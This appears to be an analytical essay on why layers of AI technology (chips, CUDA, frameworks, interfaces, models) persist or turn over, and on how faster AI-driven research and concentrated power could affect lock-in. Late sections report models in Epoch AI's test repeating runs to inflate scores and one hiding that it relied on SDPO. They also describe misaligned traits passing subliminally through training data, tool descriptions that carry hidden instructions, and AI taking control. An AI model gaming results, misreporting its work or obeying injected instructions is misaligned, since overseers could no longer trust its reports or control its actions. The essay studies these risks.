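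The solution was GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for video games. In the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Programming languages had a similar effect. Lisp and Prolog, which dominated AI until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that these tools helped keep rule-based AI popular for so long.

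Hooker's most recent example of an idea that may have lost out because of hardware is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. That slowness doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on other chips. The main weakness of Hooker's argument is that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, as she concedes.

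### Chips and networks adapt to each other

GPUs happened to suit neural networks, but chipmakers now design them for that purpose. Current networks spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers, so chipmakers add circuits for this, and researchers then prefer networks that use those circuits well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) gives two examples of this mutual adjustment. FlashAttention computes attention while moving less data in and out of a GPU's memory, and Google developed a 16-bit number format for its TPUs together with its AI software.

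The effect on a rival architecture could be large. Suppose it needs half as much arithmetic as a transformer but keeps only 15 per cent of a GPU's circuits busy, compared with 60 per cent for the transformer. It would then take twice as long to train, since 0.5/0.15 is twice 1/0.6. A laboratory that chose between them by training time would therefore reject the rival, even though it needs less arithmetic.

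Chipmakers can't quickly correct such a mismatch. Yazdanbakhsh notes that new hardware takes two to three years to develop, while methods can change in weeks or months. Hooker says a chip is worth making only if its use will last more than three years. Anyone starting a chip design now therefore has to guess which calculations will matter from about 2029 to 2032, and the safest guess is multiplying grids of numbers.

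Low-precision formats, which store each number in fewer bits, could strengthen the loop. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and about 26 at 3 bits. According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), Nvidia's Rubin chips have circuits for 3-bit numbers, while AMD's competing MI455X does not. Such circuits help only networks that tolerate rounding. MiniMax found linear attention more sensitive to rounding than full attention, so chips built for very low-precision numbers might put linear attention at a further disadvantage.

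A chip that ran only transformers would favour them even more. The startup Etched announced one in 2024, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists research designs such as AccelTran and HeTraX. But according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the designs that have reached real deployment are GPUs, TPUs, Trainium and the chips of two smaller companies, Cerebras and Groq. All of them can run other kinds of network. The recurrent layers in recent hybrids also show that today's chips allow some departures from the transformer. So far, the loop seems to favour anything built from large matrix multiplications more than transformers in particular.

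Yazdanbakhsh worries that this could change, and that developers might, for example, neglect text diffusion because it lacks efficient hardware. He recommends chips that combine fixed circuits for common operations with a flexible part for new ones, even if that makes them somewhat less efficient.

### Is it getting cheaper to leave CUDA?

CUDA matters because of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as attention, as fast as a particular chip allows. Most AI programmers never write kernels. They write PyTorch code, which calls kernels that specialists have written, so the same code can in principle run on any chip whose maker supplies equivalent kernels. Amazon has now made this possible for its Trainium chips, but Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) points out that customers with their own CUDA kernels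 are still locked in to NVIDIA.

The largest developers already use chips that don't need CUDA. Peake reports that Google trains Gemini on TPUs and that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips. Meta combines Nvidia and AMD GPUs with its own chips, partly to avoid lock-in to one supplier. But in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) mention Meta's long history of Nvidia-specific work as a complication.

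AI-written code may greatly reduce the work of switching to different chips. Shan and colleagues report that Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude over a weekend to get the software that runs the company's models working on AMD hardware. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November that Claude had cut the work of adapting software to AMD's MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days, and had written almost all the kernels. The three-day figure covers prompt processing for one model, which is a much smaller job than moving a whole training system.

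The time saved may matter more than the engineers' pay. The MI355X and its successor, the MI455X, have completely different instruction sets, so each needs new kernels. If writing them took a year, the software for one generation would be ready about when the next went on sale.

Nvidia can also use AI to write kernels, but it gains less because it already has so many. Testing is a harder problem for AMD. Each coding agent needs GPUs to test its work, and Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development. They once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but now give it a great chance if it fixes this shortage and its production problems.

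AMD is also paying customers to switch. If OpenAI and Meta buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, they will receive shares worth about 105 per cent of what they spent. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a rival technology to offer this kind of subsidy. Very large buyers can therefore leave CUDA. A small company with its own CUDA kernels and few engineers is in a weaker position, although AI-written code should help it most.

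### Commitments that run to 2045

Contracts for chips, buildings and electricity last much longer than any model. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, which run to 2045 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of which ($451.6 billion) falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part subject to conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion, so about three-quarters of the original total has neither.

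These contracts don't commit Anthropic to the transformer, because the same data centre can train many kinds of network. But they can keep older equipment in use. Suppose a unit of computation costs $100, including $60 for chips and buildings that the company has to pay for even if it stops using them. Leaving the old data centre idle would save money only if a new kind brought the full cost below $40. At $50, the company would choose the new kind when it expanded and keep running the old one. If total capacity doubled every year and all the growth went to the new kind, the old one would still be running after three years but would provide only an eighth of the total.

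### Two accounts of why deep layers last

Research on older technologies offers a more general explanation for the pattern in the table. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) describes a product as parts within parts. An aeroplane has wings, the wings have flaps and the flaps have rivets. At each level, people try several designs until one becomes dominant, and then refine it until a new design restarts the cycle. Parts at one level can therefore change quickly while those at another stay the same.

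Murmann and Frenken call a part "core" if changing it affects many of the product's functions, and "peripheral" if it affects few. Core parts are harder to improve, because a change that helps one function may harm several others. If a change had an even chance of harming each function it affected, it would have a 50 per cent chance of harming none if it affected one function, but only about a 3 per cent chance if it affected five. Core parts can still change, but usually only with many adjustments elsewhere. An interface can be a core part because many other parts rely on it.

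Fixing the core lets inventors search the designs that share it far more thoroughly, but they stop looking at all the others. Murmann and Frenken list nine features of early gliders, such as the number and shape of the wings, which allowed 12.96 million combinations. Fixing the first four features leaves 6,000 and excludes the other 99.95 per cent. The years of refinement within the transformer architecture after 2017 fit this pattern.

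In the philosopher William Wimsatt's account of generative entrenchment, a part becomes harder to change as more things come to depend on it. *Articulating Babel* (Wimsatt 2019) gives the example of computer programs that stored years as two digits. Correcting them before 2000 took an enormous amount of reprogramming and many new machines.

He also explains that a deeply entrenched part can change, but its replacement has to do the old part's main jobs and work with everything around it. In 1958 IBM released the 709, a computer built with vacuum tubes. A year later it replaced the tubes with transistors in the 7090, which ran six times as fast at half the cost. The two machines were logically identical, so existing programs still worked.

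Both accounts explain why Nvidia's customers can replace their GPUs so often while keeping CUDA. New GPUs run programs written for older ones, as the IBM 7090 did, while replacing CUDA would affect thousands of kernels and everything that calls them. The accounts also fit the rapid turnover of applications, since little else depends on them.

How much depends on a layer doesn't always explain why it has lasted. Changing tokenisation affects almost everything in a trained model, but developers often train new models from scratch and could change it then with little extra work. They have mostly kept it anyway, probably because reading raw bytes instead takes more computation.

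### How PyTorch replaced TensorFlow

Frameworks are a stronger counterexample, because a great deal depends on them and researchers have switched twice in about ten years. Theano, from the University of Montreal, was an early favourite for deep learning. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and the Montreal group announced in 2017 that it would stop developing Theano. Facebook released PyTorch the same year, and by about 2019 PyTorch had overtaken TensorFlow in papers at the main AI conferences.

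PyTorch was easier to use. In Theano and early TensorFlow, a programmer described the whole calculation first and ran it afterwards, so an error might appear far from the line that caused it. PyTorch ran each line immediately. Google made TensorFlow work similarly in 2019, but users often had to rewrite their old code, which reduced the advantage of staying with TensorFlow.

PyTorch only partly met Wimsatt's condition for a successful replacement. It kept Python, Nvidia's GPUs and the same mathematics, but it could not run TensorFlow programs. Researchers could accept this because they write most of their programs for a single project and start again for the next. Companies with products built on TensorFlow had more reason to keep it.

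A layer is therefore harder to replace when more things depend on it and when those things last longer. A framework with a million users who start new programs every year may be easier to replace than one with a thousand users who keep their programs for twenty years.

### Young interfaces that may be hardening

Even a new interface can be hard to change. Wimsatt (2013) argues that standard parts that people can combine in many ways, like letters or electronic components, can become deeply entrenched very quickly. Two interfaces in AI have this property.

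OpenAI's chat format, which many other providers accept, dates from 2023. OpenAI introduced a newer format in 2025 and recommends it for new projects, but still supports the old one.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It specifies how an AI application gets a list of what an outside tool can do and then calls the tool. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors without a standard, but only 110 with one, because each application and each tool needs only its own connection to the standard. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025. MCP has clear increasing returns to adoption, because every new tool makes it more useful to application developers and every new application makes it more useful to tool developers.

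Both interfaces are easier to replace than IPv4. A coding agent can write a short program that translates one request format into another, and agents can use many tools without MCP. An interface is more likely to become fixed where thousands of companies have connected tools that nobody maintains any longer.

Replacing an interface may also fail to remove a fault people associate with it. A tool's description reaches the model as text, so a malicious tool can hide instructions there. A new protocol could add checks, but the weakness would remain, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens. Instructions hidden in web pages and e-mails exploit the same weakness.

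### Three reasons for persistence

A layer may last because nobody knows of anything better, because people can adapt it to new needs, or because replacing it would take too much money or effort. It is locked in only if the money or effort required keeps people from switching to a better alternative. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what users would do if switching took no money or effort.

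| Reason | If switching were free | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows of anything better | Users would stay | Backpropagation, next-token prediction |
| The layer is flexible | Most users would stay and keep extending it | Python, GPUs, the transformer |
| Leaving costs too much | Many users would leave | CUDA for companies with many kernels of their own, old API formats in existing programs |

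These are judgements, and some layers, such as TSMC's position in chip manufacturing, have stayed fixed for more than one reason. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's newest chip uses the most advanced manufacturing process, 2-nanometre, while its competitors use the previous one. TSMC runs both, so chip designers have a good reason to choose it. But changing manufacturers also requires an expensive redesign, and a rival to TSMC has to build a factory first. Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for a new factory in 2017.

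It is also hard to be sure that nothing better than backpropagation exists. Hooker points out that brains seem to learn through local changes, without the global updates that today's networks rely on, so other ways of learning are possible. No one knows whether any of them would work better in a computer, and the chips that make backpropagation fast may make the alternatives too slow to test properly. In 1995 most AI researchers could have honestly said that they knew of nothing better than rule-based AI, largely because their machines ran neural networks so badly.

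## Does today's turnover predict turnover near transformative AI?

All the evidence of turnover comes from a period in which people did most of the research, many laboratories could afford to test new methods, and developers often published what they found. Premise 5 depends on the same pattern continuing when AI becomes transformative, which is safe to assume only if the causes of turnover last. AI-driven research could strengthen some of these causes, while rising costs, secrecy and concentrated power could weaken others.

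### How far AI already speeds up AI research

AI that does research could increase turnover by testing many more alternatives to established methods. It could also rewrite the old systems that make those methods hard to leave, as Claude has done with software for AMD's chips. In the displacement condition, better alternatives raise b and easier rewriting lowers c. But the AI can also improve the incumbent, which raises a.

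METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and are now up to 27 hours. If that continued for a year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

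The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

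Models also do worse at work that a program can't check. METR asked some models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations put the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time at 33 times the length in OpenAI's own work and 41 times the length in Google's.

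The most direct evidence on the speed of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

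The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be a delayed effect of the same method. If so, it shows how much one new training stage can speed up progress, but is little evidence of AI's ability to do research.

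### Faster progress without replacement

Progress in OpenAI's pre-training has also accelerated. In November 2026 the company published losses for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.022 means that the probability a model gives the correct next token rises by about 2 per cent on average, and a fall of 0.156 means that it rises by about 17 per cent.

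The break in the graph may have a mundane cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Broader indices of ability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

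A faster fall in pre-training loss, whatever its cause, is an improvement to the established method rather than turnover. Pre-training turned out to have plenty of room for improvement just when most progress seemed to come from later stages. In Adner and Kapoor's study of lithography, such room for improvement in the established technology was one of the two conditions that delayed its replacement.

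*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a new method by themselves. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cut off their internet access, and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The existing technique was SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Humans had invented it recently, and neither model had seen it.

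Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for a considerable slowdown in training and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. Two newer models that had probably read about SDPO during training also failed to match it fully, which suggests that implementing an idea was difficult even for models that already knew about it.

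This is one task in one area of research, and Owen and Bye stress that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. For now, there is stronger evidence that AI speeds up engineering and tuning than that it finds replacements for established methods. Faster tuning by itself may prolong the use of those methods.

### Money, secrecy and a compounding lead

New methods need testing at scale, and large-scale tests are becoming more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed budget that can afford a tenth of such a training run today could afford about 1/690 of one in three years. Some methods are better only at large scale, so fewer laboratories would be able to discover them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that past progress in methods has already favoured developers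 with more computation.

Abundant AI labour might not solve this problem, because experiments would still need chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling of Anthropic's pace refutes the strongest version of this objection, because growth in computing power had not accelerated. He still considers a later shortage of computing power plausible. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version of the report.

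That secrecy is a separate reason to expect less turnover. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers, and this included most of the evidence METR found most informative. The transformer spread within two years because its inventors published the design and the code. If a laboratory found an equally good replacement today and kept it private, only its own methods would change. Secrecy isn't complete, though. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* even though it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Chinese developers still describe many of their methods in detail.

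AI-driven research could also break the pattern in which followers stay a fixed number of months behind. That pattern depends on effective computation growing equally fast for everyone. For example, a leader with ten times a follower's effective computation could use its best models to increase that computation 20-fold a year, while the follower's grows tenfold.

| | Now | After three years |
|---|---|---|
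| Leader's effective computation, relative to the follower's | 10 times | 80 times |
| Time since the leader was at the follower's level | 9 months | 18 months |

The follower would still be improving very fast, but it would never catch up. Premise 3 would then fail even though progress would be faster than it is today. For this to happen, the leader would have to keep its methods and best models to itself.

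### Power and values that outlast the models

Lock-in near transformative AI might come from people or AI systems that can stop others from replacing them. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would make extremely durable institutions technically possible.

1. Computers can store a detailed record of someone's values, or a whole AI system that holds them, and correct copying errors.
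2. AI systems can run an institution according to those values. If they drift, others can compare them with the stored original and reset them.
3. An institution with unrivalled economic and military power could prevent others from overthrowing it, and could keep copies in many places in case of disaster.

Error correction is the easiest step to check. If each of three copies of a bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them is wrong about three times in a million. More copies and regular repairs reduce the risk much further. Human institutions have nothing similar. After the people who wrote a constitution die, their successors dispute what they meant, whereas an AI institution could restart a copy of the original system and ask it.

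Such an institution could upgrade its models every month and still keep its goals, so turnover among models would be no evidence against this kind of lock-in. The main objection is that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show only that such an institution is possible. Somebody would also have to gain unrivalled power, want to make their values permanent, and have AI systems that reliably follow those values. Developers can't yet guarantee that reliability.

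*Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill's Forethought essay with the roulette wheel, relies on a weaker assumption, that an event this century could affect the very long run without fixing every detail of the future. MacAskill observes that societies have changed partly because rulers die, later generations have different views, and new technology upsets the balance of power. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes. AI systems don't age, their designers can choose the values of the next generation of systems, and invention may slow once people or AIs have found most possible technologies.

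An opponent can answer that if better reasoning led all societies towards similar values, their early differences would fade even without deaths and revolutions. That depends on whether those in power allow such reasoning and act on it. MacAskill's argument therefore gives a reason to expect less change eventually, but doesn't show that the slowdown will coincide with transformative AI.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how lock-in could happen without a dictator. Models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from text that those users have written. If people treat a model's answer as independent evidence, the same evidence is counted repeatedly. Suppose 100 people each measure some quantity once and a model pools the results. Each person then adds the model's 100 measurements to their own, as if they were new, and the model pools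 everything again. It now appears to have 10,100 measurements instead of 100, so everyone believes the average is about ten times as precise as it is, and later evidence against it will have far too little effect.

Qiu and colleagues show mathematically that strong enough mutual trust can make a group settle on a false belief, and they simulate the loop with language-model agents. They also analysed WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and found that the diversity of what users wrote fell suddenly after new model versions were released and stayed lower. The main objection is that the data are observational, so the new versions may have attracted different users or encouraged different tasks. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. If their explanation is right, though, replacing one model with another did not stop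 the narrowing and may have caused it.

Jedlička would object that all three accounts overlook how people react. He criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from humans for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that fear of advanced AI could set off conflicts that redirect or reverse AI development. Political resistance could therefore force turnover that a market would not produce. It is most likely to succeed before any company, government or AI system has the power to suppress it.

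### The clock problem

If AI compresses ten years of progress in methods into one, training methods could turn over several times in that year, but a layer that takes three years to replace would not turn over at all. Even if that layer keeps turning over at today's rate, there might be no opportunity to correct anything during the year that matters.

The outcome depends on how much of the replacement AI can speed up. If a replacement normally takes T years, of which w are work that AI makes ten times as fast, it will take

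T − w + w/10

For T = 3, this falls below one year only if w is at least 2.2 years, or 74 per cent of the total. The table gives invented examples.

| Replacement | Usual time | Part that AI speeds up tenfold | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for a different chip | 12 months | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| The model in a large company's support system | 6 months | 4 months | 10 weeks |
| A new kind of chip, from design to volume production | 36 months | 12 months | 25 months |
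| A law | 36 months | 6 months | 31 months |

The chip arrives eleven months sooner than it would have, but it is further behind the methods that run on it, because those methods advance by 21 years' worth of progress while it is in development, instead of three. The chips, data centres and laws that exist when the acceleration starts will probably still be in place when it ends, and AI researchers will design their methods to suit them.

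A tenfold acceleration is far from certain. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress didn't keep accelerating. Ten years of progress would then take between three and five years, long enough for a layer that lasts three years to be replaced once. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers the case in which the acceleration compounds, where a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the acceleration may or may not compound.

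People may also use the slow layers to correct the others. A regulator that needs a year to investigate a model would finish after the developer had replaced that model many times. Fast turnover of models would then leave less oversight than slow turnover, even if no single model lasted.

### What successors inherit

Replacing a model doesn't remove its faults if the successor learns them. Developers use older models to grade new ones, and they train new models on older models' answers and on web text that older models wrote. A harmful habit visible in such text can pass to any model trained on it, whatever its architecture.

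*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that some traits can also pass through seemingly unrelated text. In the basic experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, and trained a second copy on them without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training. Numbers from a copy that had not been told to love owls had no such effect.

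Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained another teacher to write insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave misaligned answers, such as recommending violence, nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for control models.

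The likely explanation is that teacher and student began with the same weights. Imagine a network with two weights. Raising either one increases the numbers it writes, and raising the second also increases its preference for owls. Training raised the teacher's weights by 1 and 2, so its numbers are 3 higher than the student's. When the student is trained to match those numbers, gradient descent raises both of its weights, which also increases its preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move it away from the teacher's other behaviour, and usually moves it closer.

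The same explanation implies that the effect is limited, because in a network with different starting weights, the second weight might have nothing to do with owls. The trait usually failed to pass between models built on different base models. A follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), traced the effect to a small number of tokens that teachers with different preferences would have written differently. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

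Hidden inheritance is therefore most likely among models that share a base, for example when a company trains several specialists and distils them into one model. It is much less likely when a company pre-trains a successor from new random weights, or when one company distils another's model. In those cases, filtering the training text should work better, although it can remove only the faults that people recognise.

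The same training methods can also reproduce a fault that a successor did not inherit. In Epoch AI's test, models from two competing companies repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their reasoning included the fact that this would inflate their results. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score in ways its developers did not intend. One of the newer models, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on SDPO without saying so. A researcher who changed provider or waited for the next version would still have had to check the assistant's reports.

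### Replacement and the first critical try

Replacing a model can correct a failure only if people survive the failure and can see that it happened. Yudkowsky's argument about the "first critical try" concerns survival on the first occasion that people run an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. If that try fails, nobody will be left to replace the AI, however quickly earlier models were replaced.

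Rapid turnover also creates more chances for failure, since every new model can fail in new ways. If each of ten successive models had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody could undo, the chance of avoiding any such disaster would be about 60 per cent. Turnover would make people safer only if learning from each model reduced the risk of the next.

Carlsmith replies that weaker systems give developers this kind of practice. Epoch AI's test is a small example. The models misreported their work, nobody was harmed, and researchers now know to look for repeated runs that a write-up leaves out. Such practice helps against any fault that appears in weak systems and works the same way in strong ones.

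Turnover is less useful against faults that appear only when an AI could succeed in taking control. How a model behaves when it has no chance of taking control is little evidence of what it would do with a good chance, just as an employee without access to the safe has never had to resist robbing it. Faults may also become harder to see. Owen and Bye could judge the models' claims because they had a human result to compare them with and time to read the records. Reviewers may have neither when the research is something no person has done and moves at ten times the present speed.

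A deliberate slowdown would give people more time to learn from each generation. Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and that no laboratory cross a limit until it has reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but objects that pre-training loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. If such limits held, a layer that takes three years to replace might still be replaced in time. But the limits would have to bind every laboratory near the frontier, including any whose lead was already compounding.
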